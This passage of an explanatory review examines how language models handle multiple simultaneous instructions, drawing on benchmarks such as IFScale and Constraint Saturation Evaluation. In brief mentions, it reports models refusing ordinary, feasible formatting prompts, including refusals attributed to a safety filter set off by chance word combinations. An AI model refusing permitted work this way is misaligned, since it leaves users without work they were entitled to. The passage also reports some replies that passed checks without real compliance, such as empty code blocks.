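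Abdin and colleagues sorted the titles in each answer into three groups: books that weren't by the author ("irrelevant"), books by the author that met all the other conditions, and books by the author that failed at least one. They also measured completeness, the share of the correct books the model found, and counted an answer as entirely correct only if it contained every correct book and no others. GPT-4 did one version of the task using only what it had learned in training, and another with a list of the author's books and their dates in the prompt.

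| GPT-4 | One condition, no list | One condition, list | Two conditions, no list | Two conditions, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles not by the author | 26% | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| Titles by the author that met the conditions | 51% | 78% | 34% | 54% |
| Titles by the author that failed a condition | 24% | 21% | 35% | 46% |
| Completeness | 24% | 70% | 12% | 52% |
| Entirely correct answers | 8% | 31% | 6% | 19% |

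With the list, the answers included almost no books by other authors and were far more complete, so much of the difficulty was in finding candidates. But failing to recall the right books can't explain all the errors, because even with the list in the prompt, more than a fifth of the titles failed a single further condition, and nearly half failed at least one of two.

Asking GPT-4 to list the author's books before answering didn't help. About 42% of the titles on those lists were not by the author, and neither were 33% of the titles in the final answers. One request was for books by the political scientist Russell Humke Fitzgibbon with titles starting with "v". GPT-4 first gave titles about the Vatican, which started with "v" but weren't Fitzgibbon's, then books on the Catholic Church that met neither condition. It apparently dropped the author, the most basic condition in the request, to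 find titles with the right first letter.

Some of the failures look like difficulty applying a condition across a whole list. GPT-4 was given the full list of Gabriel García Márquez's books and had to pick out the titles ending in "a". It chose *In Evil Hour* and *Of Love and Other Demons*, and missed *Love in the Time of Cholera*. When asked about one title at a time, it judged the last letter correctly in 80% of cases, but only 31% of the titles it selected from full lists had the right ending. The required format may have contributed, because it put a reason before each title, which encourages the model to justify a candidate, and left no place to reject one.

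Independent failures come close to explaining the drop in success when a second condition is added. Abdin and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their figures allow a rough version. With the list supplied, GPT-4's success rate for single conditions averages 71%, weighting each type of condition by how often it occurs in the two-condition requests. If the two conditions failed independently, about 51% of titles would meet both, and 54% actually did. About 8% of the single-condition requests had no correct answer, which may have lowered the single-condition rates, and correcting for this could raise the prediction to about 60%. Without the list, counting only books that were by the author, the prediction is roughly 47% to 55%, and the actual figure was 49%. Retrieval competition could therefore account for only a few percentage points of the drop.

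These success rates are out of date. GPT-4 is several generations behind the models of late 2026, which can also look up an author's books and check the titles by running code. The separate measures are still useful, because a single score would not have shown that the list removed one kind of error but left much of another.

### Ranking by several conditions

*Multi-Conditional Ranking with Large Language Models* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested somewhat later models on a related task. Each model received three, five or seven items and had to put them in order by one, two or three conditions. For example, a model might have to sort films by rating but put one particular film last. Each condition had a stated priority, which settled any conflicts. The models, including GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-mini, did well with three items and one condition. With seven items and three conditions, they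 produced the correct order almost 0% of the time.

The near-zero score exaggerates the failure because an order counts as correct only if every item is in the right place. If a model placed each of seven items correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole order right in under 3% of cases. The share of items actually in the right place remained substantial.

GPT-4 evidently fails mostly because it has trouble applying all the conditions at once, not because it misreads them. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had it extract the conditions and sort them by priority, it did so correctly in about 97% of cases with short items, whether there were two conditions or three. Having models apply the extracted conditions one after another raised accuracy by up to 14.4 percentage points.

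Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested systems built for document search, which did considerably worse. One of them, ColBERT, compares each token of a query with all the tokens of a document, keeps the best similarity for each query token, and adds these up. Failing a condition therefore doesn't rule a document out, and one that fits two conditions extremely well can outscore one that fits three moderately well. This may not have caused the poor results, because a request to put one item last has little to do with similarity, and ColBERT's developers didn't design it for such requests. But the scoring method is a good reason for a search agent to check each document against every condition instead of trusting its rank.

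### Attention to the words of a condition

If conditions compete for attention, a model should attend less to the ones it fails to meet. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in the three sizes of Llama 2, a family of open models. They used more than 40,000 prompts. Most had one condition, such as giving a particular basketball player's birth year, and others had two, such as naming a Nobel Prize winner born in a particular city.

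They built a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts from a network's internal values whether an answer will be right. For each attention head in each layer, they recorded the attention weight that the last token before the answer gave to the words of the condition. If the condition was several tokens long, they took the highest weight. The largest Llama 2 has 80 layers with 64 heads each, which makes 5,120 numbers per condition. The probe multiplies each number by a coefficient learned from examples, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

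P(condition met) = σ(w·A + b)

Here A is the list of attention weights, w the list of coefficients, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For requests with two conditions, they multiplied the two probabilities, which treats the conditions as independent.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found a strong connection between accuracy and how much the attention operations contributed from the player's name. They sorted 13,631 questions about basketball players by the size of that contribution. The largest Llama 2 model gave the correct year for 31% of questions in the fifth with the smallest contribution and 91% in the fifth with the largest.

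They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For single conditions within two-condition requests, the values ranged from 0.60 to 0.93. For whole requests put to the largest model, the probe scored 0.84 on books, 0.77 on words with given first and last letters, and 0.71 on Nobel laureates. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer, another natural predictor of success, scored 0.76, 0.66 and 0.75 on the same tasks. The probe can also indicate which condition is likely to fail, which a single probability for the whole answer can't.

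These results don't prove that low attention causes a condition to fail, because fame could explain both. A model has probably read more about Michael Jordan than about an obscure player, so it could both respond more strongly to his name and know his year of birth. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that attention weights predicted how well known a player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. Fame predicted correct answers less well than attention did (0.74 against 0.81 for the largest model), which suggests that fame isn't the whole explanation. But the researchers measured fame by the number of links on the player's Wikidata page, which is only a rough guide to what the model learned in training.

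To test whether attention to a condition's words causes a model to meet the condition, researchers could increase that attention, leave everything else alone, and check whether the model met the condition more often. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest this as future work. Gong's later experiment with streams of letters gives reason to doubt that more attention would help much, because sharpening the attention of the relevant heads barely improved the models' answers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report failures in which the model did attend to the condition.

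Even a causal link would not show that the two conditions compete for attention. Attention to the birthplace might be low because the city is obscure, whether or not the prompt also mentions the Nobel Prize. Testing for competition would require measuring attention to the birthplace with and without the second condition in the prompt.

### Are broad conditions lost first?

ACT-R predicts that a search should lose broad conditions before narrow ones. Raw success rates often show the opposite. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked the largest Llama 2 for words with given first and last letters, it succeeded 42% of the time on the fifth of requests with the most possible answers and 12% on the fifth with the fewest. But raw rates include successes by chance, which are more common for broad conditions.

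We can use Abdin and colleagues' figures to allow for luck. The table covers requests that supplied the list and set one further condition. The second column gives the average share of an author's books that meet the condition. A model that ignored the condition and picked books at random would score roughly this much. The last column gives GPT-4's accuracy when it judged one title at a time. Half of those titles met the condition, so guessing would score 50%.

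| Condition | Author's books that fit | GPT-4's selected titles that fit | Single titles judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No city in the title | 92% | 93% | 54% |
| No person's name in the title | 77% | 90% | 65% |
| Number of words in the title | 47% | 63% | 58% |
| Person's name in the title | 23% | 84% | 70% |
| Year of publication | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Last letter | 11% | 31% | 80% |
| First letter | 10% | 79% | 96% |
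| City in the title | 8% | 66% | 56% |

The broadest condition, titles without a city, has the highest success rate and the least visible influence. GPT-4 scored 93% on it and could have scored 92% by ignoring it. On the first letter, one of the narrowest conditions, GPT-4 scored 79%, where chance would give 10%. The word-count results look even weaker than they do in the table once near matches are considered, because Abdin and colleagues also accepted titles one word too long or too short, which makes success by chance more likely.

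This fits the prediction, but the conditions differ in more than breadth. The two broadest are prohibitions, and GPT-4 was poor at judging whether even a single title met them, though some of those figures come from only a few dozen cases. A condition on a title's last letter is as narrow as one on its first, yet it had far less influence. Abdin and colleagues suggest that the model would have to plan several tokens ahead to end a title on a given letter. Each request also had only one condition besides the author, so a broad condition can't have lost out to a narrow one.

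Yuksekgonul and colleagues' two-condition requests do pit conditions against each other. The words task is the clearest case, because conditions on the first and last letters are about equally broad. The three Llama 2 models met the first-letter condition 85% to 93% of the time and the last-letter condition 23% to 32% of the time. Execution difficulty, unlike breadth, can explain a gap of that size, because a model that works from left to right writes the first letter immediately.

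When asked for a Nobel laureate born in a particular city, the models named someone who had won the prize 62% to 74% of the time, but someone born in the right city only 6% to 16% of the time. The city is much the narrower condition among laureates, but the models may have missed it for other reasons. A laureate's birthplace is often obscure, and ACT-R predicts that a familiar near match, such as a famous laureate from elsewhere, will be retrieved instead. The prompt also made an open refusal less likely by starting the model's reply with "Yes, the person's name is".

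To isolate breadth, an experimenter would have to vary it within one type of condition, so that the model performs the same kind of check each time. For instance, the requests could ask for books by the same author published within a range of 5, 20 or 50 years. If models drop broad conditions first, the wider ranges should affect the answers less, after subtracting the matches expected by chance. The difference between wide and narrow ranges should also grow when the request includes a second, narrower condition.

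## How the number of conditions affects compliance

Researchers can test whether conditions compete for retrieval or fail independently by adding more conditions to a request. If the bank employee adds five rules to the five in the savings email, competition should make the model more likely to omit the closing date, and the rate at which it follows each condition should fall. If failures are independent, only the rate at which it follows all the conditions should fall.

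In experiments, adding conditions lowers both the rate at which a model meets each condition and the rate at which it meets all of them. *When Instructions Multiply* added between one and ten compatible conditions to each of 216 writing tasks and checked the replies with a program. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) gives the figures for GPT-4o. The model met a single condition 94% of the time. When given ten, it met 85% of the individual conditions but met all ten in only 21% of replies. If the per-condition rate had stayed at 94% and failures were independent, the model would have met all ten in 54% of replies. At 85%, the same calculation gives 20%, close to the observed 21%. Having more conditions to meet therefore accounts for a little over half of the drop from 94% to 21%, and the lower per-condition rate accounts for the rest.

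(The choice of judge matters here. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the ten-condition replies when it acted as judge, against 21% for the program, so studies that rely on such judges probably understate the decline.)

*SWE-IF* (2025) attributes a similar sharp drop in coding tasks to the success rates for each instruction multiplying together. Most of the advanced models tested scored below 50% on meeting three or more instructions at once, and even the best scored below 90% on a single one. If multiplication were the only cause, a model would score below 50% on three instructions only if it met each one less than about 79% of the time. Models also did better when the instructions arrived over several turns, by around 8% on one of the two benchmarks. Independent failures don't predict that improvement, though models in the multi-turn version could also revise their code after each instruction.

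### Fifteen models and up to twelve conditions

Vasileva measured the decline in most detail, with a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Each prompt gives a topic and between one and twelve conditions in random order. The conditions come from 36 types, such as an exact number of sentences, a banned letter, an acrostic, a Markdown table, or numbers that add up to a given total. A program rejects sets of conditions that can't all be met at once, which removes about a third of the random sets of four and 98% of the sets of twelve. Fifteen models from eight families answered 4,527 prompts. Fixed rules, not a language model, decided each of the 369,753 checks.

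Averaged over the models, the per-condition rate for k conditions closely follows

rate(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each added condition costs about 8% of whatever rate is left. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight conditions, and it then predicted the rates for nine to twelve within 0.2 percentage points. At eight conditions the per-condition rate was about 41% and the joint rate 5.7%. Twelve of the fifteen models met all the conditions less than half of the time once there were three, or even fewer. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test though no longer a current one, reached that point at seven.

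The table gives per-condition rates for five of the models. The last column is the joint rate expected at eight conditions if each condition failed independently at the model's average rate.

| Model | 1 condition | 8 conditions | 12 conditions | Independent joint rate at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 17% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 41.2% | 36.3% | 0.08% |
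| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 17.9% | under 0.01% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 11.6% | under 0.01% |
| Average of all 15 | 70.7% | 40.8% | 29.2% | 1.5% |

The average declines smoothly, but individual models vary widely. Claude 4.7 Opus improved at first, reaching 84.8% with three conditions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance rate had fallen by almost half at that point. Harder conditions don't seem to explain the general decline, because the conditions in long prompts were, on average, no harder to follow alone than those in short prompts.

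Part of the decline may come from limits on output length rather than from trouble following instructions. Some models reason at length before they answer, and a limit can cut them off. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth with a limit of 4,096 tokens and second with 16,384. Vasileva used the larger limit for that model only, so the others may have run out of tokens on the longer prompts.

### Whether conditions fail together

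To test for interference, Vasileva calculated φ (phi), a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 if failing one condition doesn't change the chance of failing the other, and 1 if every reply either meets both conditions or fails both. It is negative if replies that meet one condition are more likely to fail the other, as one would expect if both conditions needed something that only one could use.

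Across 601 pairs of conditions, the mean correlation between meeting one condition and meeting the other was +0.067. If a model meets each of two conditions 41% of the time, this correlation raises the chance of meeting both from 16.8% to 18.4%. Only one pair had a correlation below −0.05. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between conditions that depend on the same feature of the output. For example, an acrostic that spells DREAM needs five sentences, so if the prompt also asks for exactly five sentences, a reply with six fails both. Pairs that shared such a feature had an average absolute correlation of 0.113, compared with 0.058 for other pairs.

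An earlier abstract of the study, which covered 30 types of condition and 14 models, reported a mean correlation of only 0.017. It also describes a test in which models had to select items from images. Vasileva found a correlation of 0.89 there, because a model that misperceives a scene gets most of the conditions about it wrong at once. The measure can evidently detect a strong common cause.

Vasileva concludes from the weak correlations in text that the joint rate is approximately the product of the per-condition rates, but the averages don't fit this. The average per-condition rate was 0.41, which gives 0.0008 when raised to the eighth power, and the actual joint rate was about seventy times higher.

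Some of the gap comes from averaging unequal models. If one model meets 70% of conditions and another meets 11%, their average is about 41%. If failures were independent, the first would meet all eight conditions 5.8% of the time and the second practically never, so their average joint rate would be 2.9%. The same calculation for the fifteen real models gives the 1.5% in the table, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of it. The 1.5% is much closer to 5.7%, but still almost four times too low.

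Failures must therefore cluster in some replies, and this pattern appears within single models. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of individual conditions when given six. If its failures had been independent, it would have met all six about 40% of the time, but it did so at least 50% of the time. With five conditions, Claude 4.7 Opus would have met all of them 33% of the time if its failures had been independent, but it also did so at least 50% of the time.

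Models meet all of a prompt's conditions more often than independent failures would predict, partly because some prompts happen to contain easier conditions and some replies fail as a whole. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible prompts they failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required tags less than half of the time, and when it didn't, the program checked its reasoning along with the answer. Suppose a model fails every condition in 60% of its replies and independently meets each condition 75% of the time in the rest. Its per-condition rate is 30%, about the same as Gemini's at eight conditions. It would meet all eight conditions in 4% of its replies, but if all failures were independent, the same per-condition rate would give less than 0.01%.

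The φ test is poorly suited to detecting whole-reply failures. Vasileva calculated φ separately for each model and then took the median, so a minority of models whose conditions all fail together hardly affects the median. Small correlations also add up over many conditions. Suppose a model meets each of eight conditions 41% of the time, and every pair has a correlation of 0.067 because some replies are generally better than others. It would then meet all eight in about 0.5% of replies, six times the product of the individual rates.

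Vasileva reports that the rate of meeting all conditions together was higher than independence predicts for every number of conditions up to eleven. With only one condition, the surplus was 26 percentage points, which can't come from conditions helping each other. The prediction uses each condition's average over prompts of all lengths, and that average is too low for short prompts. The comparison is fairer at eight conditions, where the surplus was about 4 points.

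### Whether this rules out cue overload

Low correlations are compatible with strong interference. Suppose a model meets each of two conditions 90% of the time when the prompt contains only that condition and 60% of the time when it contains both, and that failures on the two conditions are independent. The correlation is zero, even though adding either condition reduces compliance with the other by 30 percentage points. Vasileva calculated φ from replies to prompts that contained both conditions, so it does not measure cue overload, which concerns how adding a second condition affects compliance with the first.

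The falling per-condition rate is better evidence on whether load affects compliance, and it suggests some effect. If every model had kept the rate it achieved with a single condition, and failures were independent, the models would have met all eight conditions in an average of 15% of replies. With the rates the models actually had, the figure is 1.5%. Vasileva's results are therefore good evidence against the idea that following one condition makes a model less likely to follow another in the same reply, but not against the idea that models follow every condition less often as the list grows.

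Extra conditions can lower compliance without competing for retrieval, though. Kutomanov points out that when conditions apply to the same text, each one narrows the choices left for the others, so the task gets harder even for a writer who remembers every rule. In the coding tasks from *When Instructions Multiply*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines to 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2% of the time with five other rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. Another rule required a licence notice, so a model could remember the limit and still break it by copying a notice with long lines.

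Kutomanov tried to remove this problem with rules that can't affect each other. Each rule replaces one word with another, such as "lake" with "stone", in a text of random words. GPT-4o mini still got worse as the list grew, so the number of conditions matters even when they don't interact. It could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, or 18 to 19 if every word in the text needed replacing. This looks more like an effect of list length than cue overload, because "lake" belongs to only one rule, and so has a fan of one, however long the list gets. Rules with an identical form may also be easy to confuse.

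These numbers also cast doubt on a general limit of five or six conditions, the point where Vasileva says reliable compliance breaks down. GPT-4o mini could apply dozens of word swaps, even though it is a much weaker model than GPT-5.5. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because the share of correct replacements is a per-condition rate, but the kind of condition matters at least as much as the number.

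The simpler explanation for why conditions failed together in Vasileva's tests is that one wrong sentence count breaks them all, whether or not the model retrieved every rule. Cue overload could also explain it, since several of the conditions share the cue "sentence". To tell the two apart, an experimenter could compare the effect of adding an acrostic with that of adding an unrelated condition of equal difficulty. If cues are overloaded, the acrostic should reduce compliance with a condition on sentence count more than the unrelated condition does. The experimenter would have to choose an acrostic that needs the same number of sentences as the sentence-count condition, and score the acrostic only in replies with that number of sentences.

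Purpura and colleagues used more businesslike conditions, up to 20 at a time, and report that some pairs of conditions help each other and others conflict. They count how often a reply meets both conditions in a pair. That rate is low whenever either condition is hard, so it can show a conflict only when compared with the rate for each condition alone. If a model meets each of two independent conditions half the time, it will meet both 25% of the time even though they don't interfere. Stylistic conditions plausibly interact more than counts and acrostics do, because supporting every claim, for example, makes it harder to keep a text short.

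A memory task that Kutomanov reviews matches cue overload more closely. Wang and Sun had models read a stream of updates to labelled values and then give the latest value for each label. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of outdated values, much as activation falls with the logarithm of the fan in ACT-R. When they kept input length constant and increased the number of labels, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two labels to below 5% with 46. Models can therefore suffer from this kind of interference. But the task is better evidence about retrieving one item from many than about following several rules together, because outdated values are wrong answers, while all ten rules for an email apply.

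### Near misses and forced choices

Many of the failures in Vasileva's tests were not cases of neglect. For some of the conditions, the table shows how often models met each one when it was the only condition, and how often they met it on average over prompts of all lengths. The last column shows the gap between partial credit and the full pass rate, in percentage points.

| Condition | Alone | All prompts | Partial credit gap |
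|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% | 20 |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% | 20 |
| Bullet list of a given length | 99% | 67% | 3 |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% | 2 |
| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% | 10 |
| All words within a length range | 82% | 47% | 50 |
| No word used twice | 47% | 28% | 50 |

With each added condition, compliance with conditions on the structure of the text fell about twice as much, relative to its original rate, as compliance with conditions on particular words or letters. Types with a large gap between partial and full compliance also tended to decline faster (a rank correlation of 0.58). This would fit execution difficulty as an explanation, but the gaps in the last two rows are weak evidence for it, for the same reason as with letter bans. The sentence and paragraph counts are more informative because all the models could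 meet them alone, which makes inability a poor explanation for the later failures. But a reply with six sentences instead of five doesn't clearly show that the model ignored the rule.

A model can fail to meet a condition even when it tries. One prompt had a single condition, asking for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted the words and corrected mistakes, but still failed with counts of 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end. Passing doesn't always prove real compliance. When a prompt asked for blocks of code, 82% of the replies that passed contained empty blocks.

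Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts with contradictory conditions. When a prompt banned a letter and required words containing it, models included the words 73% to 100% of the time and obeyed the ban at most 7% of the time. When a prompt banned digits and required numbers written as digits, models obeyed the ban 84% to 91% of the time and almost never included the numbers. Adding two to six other conditions to the banned-letter prompts barely changed the results. Models still included the words 82% to 89% of the time and obeyed the ban 0% to 4% of the time.

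When prompts had many conditions that couldn't all be met, models dropped exact word and character counts first and mostly obeyed bans on a single word. These are forced choices rather than neglect, but they suggest that which condition a model drops is fairly predictable. Vasileva describes models' tendency to break a letter ban as a preference for including something concrete over avoiding something abstract. The tendency may just reflect difficulty, because models obeyed a letter ban only about half the time even when it was the only condition.

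### From twelve conditions to thousands

Near misses become less common when there are hundreds of simple conditions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on IFScale, a benchmark in which they had to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words. A program counted a required word as omitted if it was absent, and as altered if the report contained only a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability". The table shows what share of the words five of the models included, and how many they omitted for each one they altered when the list had 500 words.

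| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | Omitted per altered word at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% | 7 |
| o3 (high effort) | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% | 14 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% | 35 |

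When GPT-4o had 50 words to include, it altered almost two for each one it omitted. With 500, it omitted 14 for each one it altered. Omissions are closer to the missing closing date than most of Vasileva's failures are, because the required word is absent. Altered words aren't always failed attempts, since a business report may well contain "strategic" without any prompting. Omissions aren't always retrieval failures either. With 500 words to include, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word would have had to come from the list. Some words may have been left out because the report was short.

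The conditions also constrain each other, because the model has to fit all the words into one coherent text, which gets harder as the list grows. Listing 500 words would be trivial, as Kutomanov notes, but Jaroslawicz and colleagues had the model try again if it did that.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. Some models hold up until a threshold and then drop, some decline steadily, and some drop quickly and then level off at a low compliance rate. If the words on the list shared a fixed weight equally, as cues do in ACT-R, most of the decline should come early. Each word's share would fall by 0.08 when the list grew from 10 to 50 words, but by only 0.002 when it grew from 250 to 500. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout fit that pattern. o3's score instead hardly changed up to 250 words and then fell by 35 points. Attention can produce a late drop like this if its scores for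 the relevant tokens are high enough. But o3 also reasons before it answers, and it could have failed late because it stopped checking the list or stopped writing.

Newer models do far better on this task. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026. According to its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*, the new models were perfect or nearly so at 500 words, and Arize needed a vocabulary of 10,000 words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

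The type of failure changed as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes broke off partway through a report with a message that it could not fit so many words in a reply. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused, which Arize attributes to a safety filter triggered by chance combinations of words. Only the models that left words out without saying so failed in the same way as the bank email.

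A model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still misses about 50, so the rate at which it includes all of them is probably close to zero. Yet the same model, which could include nearly all of those words, met all of Vasileva's conditions less than half the time when there were seven. A required word can go anywhere in the text, and nothing written later can undo it, whereas a sentence count can still go wrong until the text ends.

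## Which kinds of condition are dropped, and where they stand in the prompt

Unlike a required word, the closing date in the bank email has to go in the last line, so the model can't add it until it gets there. In people, remembering to do something later, such as passing on a message when a colleague arrives, is called prospective memory. By analogy, models should be most likely to drop instructions to do something late in a reply. One set of experiments on language models found this pattern, but another found that models drop prohibitions first.

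### Remembering to act later

In a typical prospective memory experiment, people work on one task while waiting for a cue that belongs to another. In *Sleep-dependent prospective memory consolidation is impaired with aging*, participants judged whether words such as "hockey" belonged to categories such as "sport". They also had to perform certain actions, without reminders, when certain words appeared. Some actions were related to their cues, such as unplugging earphones at the word "phone", and others were unrelated, such as closing a book at "mirror". A related cue is more likely to bring the action to mind by itself.

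When people have to keep watching for a cue, which psychologists call monitoring, their main task slows down. *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember* (2008) reports that the size of this slowdown depends on how many cues they are watching for. That result concerns the main task, so it doesn't show that people with more cues miss more of them. Where the cue appears also matters. Hicks, Cook and Marsh, in *Detecting event-based prospective memory cues*, found that changing the cue affected people's responses only when the cue lay outside the focus of their attention.

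By these standards, the last line of an email is a poor cue, because nothing in a half-written email marks the next line as the last. A closing date also has no special connection with endings, unlike "We look forward to welcoming you". If the fan effect extends to intentions, the many other phrases already associated with the end of an email put the date at a further disadvantage.

People have some help remembering what they still have to do, because unfulfilled intentions stay more active in memory than other contents, according to *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions*. A language model has no obvious counterpart to this, but it doesn't have to store the rule, because the rule stays in the prompt.

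### Rules about the ending

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested the analogy with more than 8,000 prompts. Each prompt contained one formatting rule, such as writing an essay in capital letters. Most also included a second task, which was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one to five maths problems or a news article to summarise. Without a second task, the three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B) followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time.

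The second task lowered compliance in every case. Mittal gives the range as 2% to 21%, though the detailed results run from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. The drop didn't grow steadily with the number of maths problems. DeepSeek followed the rule 78.5% of the time with one problem, 84.4% with three and 72.2% with five. The largest drop, for o4-mini with five problems, was not statistically significant because that test had far fewer replies.

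The kind of rule made a bigger difference. With one added maths problem, compliance with a required final phrase fell by 50 percentage points in DeepSeek and 17 in the other two models. Compliance with replying in JSON, a data format, fell by 50 points in Llama, and compliance with writing an exact number of bullet points fell by 44 in DeepSeek. All three models still obeyed bans on certain words, and compliance with the ban on commas fell only in DeepSeek, by 11 points. But each type of rule had only six prompts, which Mittal ran three times with different maths problems. A prompt that fails in all three runs lowers compliance by 17 points, so three such prompts could account for a 50-point drop.

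Mittal's explanation is that a prohibition applies to every token, so the model can enforce it constantly, whereas a final phrase must be produced long after the instruction. The results fit this only in part. Writing in capitals also applies to every token, yet compliance with it fell by 17 to 22 points in all three models. The JSON requirement applies from the first character of a reply, and a bullet count has no special link to the ending. A postscript does come at the end, but when Mittal combined up to five rules, DeepSeek always added the required postscript, Llama did so 99% of the time, and o4-mini 78%. Vasileva also found that added conditions reduced compliance most for rules that models had to track throughout a text.

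Many of the failures Mittal found look like confusion about what the rule covered. Mittal read all 187 replies in which a model did the extra task correctly but broke a rule it had followed without that task. In 44 of them, the model wrote the required ending and then went on to the second task. For example, one prompt asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and had no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. In its reply, o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. It had remembered the rule and applied it to the song, as the prompt arguably asked.

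Other prompts were less ambiguous. One required DeepSeek to avoid commas "in your response", and it rewrote a sentence without any but then put two in its answer to the maths problem. Mittal describes 169 of the 187 replies as following the rule in one part but not in another. The experiment can't distinguish rules the model lost from rules it interpreted as applying only to the first task. Mittal's reminder restored compliance to at least 90%, but this doesn't resolve the doubt, because the prompts with the reminder also left out the original writing task.

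The effects of load and the number of rules can add up. With five rules, o4-mini met all of them in 55% of replies when there was no maths problem and in 32.5% when there were three. Llama's rate fell from 95% to 75%, while DeepSeek's stayed at 65%.

Mittal also tested whether models show the drop in performance that monitoring causes in people. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 6 to 10 points when the prompt included a formatting rule. Some of this may come from the scoring, because the program sometimes took the first capital letter from A to D as the answer, which could be the wrong letter if the rule required a reply in capitals. In maths, o4-mini's accuracy fell much further, from 93% to 27%, but the first figure is for single problems without a rule and the second is for sets of three problems with a rule, so little of the fall can be confidently attributed to the rule itself.

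### Prohibitions over a long conversation

A study at ICML, a machine-learning conference, seems to contradict Mittal. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested twelve models in 4,416 simulated conversations about a server fault. At turn 2, the model read a policy with eight formatting rules, three requiring something in every reply and five prohibiting something. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the fault, and a program checked the summary against the rules.

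In one model, Mistral Large 3, compliance with the prohibition on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. The headline result gives these figures as compliance with prohibitions in general, and contrasts them with compliance with requirements, which stayed at 100%. Gamage recorded compliance with each rule for four models. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules. The table shows how often the other three followed each rule at turns 5 and 25. Each figure is based on 30 conversations.

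| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with "[AUDIT-OK]" | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
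| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

Most of the prohibitions held, as in Mittal's experiment. The two studies' results also match for endings, at least for Qwen, which left out the end marker in more than half of its replies at every depth. Here the rule clearly covered the whole reply, so Qwen's failures are better evidence of a problem with deferred acts than Mittal's song is. They are also the closest match to the missing closing date. The ban on bullet points, which models increasingly broke, still needs an explanation.

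Gamage attributes the decline to length, arguing that a growing conversation takes attention weight away from the policy, but did not measure attention. In some conversations, Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud tools. At turn 5, this lowered compliance with the bullet ban from 73% to 50% in Mistral and from 60% to 10% in Qwen. By turn 25, however, Mistral obeyed the ban 20% of the time with or without the extra text, and at turn 16 it did slightly better with it. Two other models also received neutral text of similar length in place of the tool descriptions. By Gamage's estimate, length accounted for 38% of the effect in one and none in the other. Length can therefore contribute to the decline, but it can't fully explain it.

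Visible examples in the conversation are another possible cause. When a model begins a reply with "STATUS:", it can copy that example in its next reply. Obeying a ban on bullet points adds no such example, but breaking it leaves a bullet point for the model to copy. Nemotron's compliance with the incident number instruction rose from 37% to 100%, as one would expect if examples accumulate. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate this effect from a loss of attention, and proposes repeating the late turns with a history in which every earlier reply is correct.

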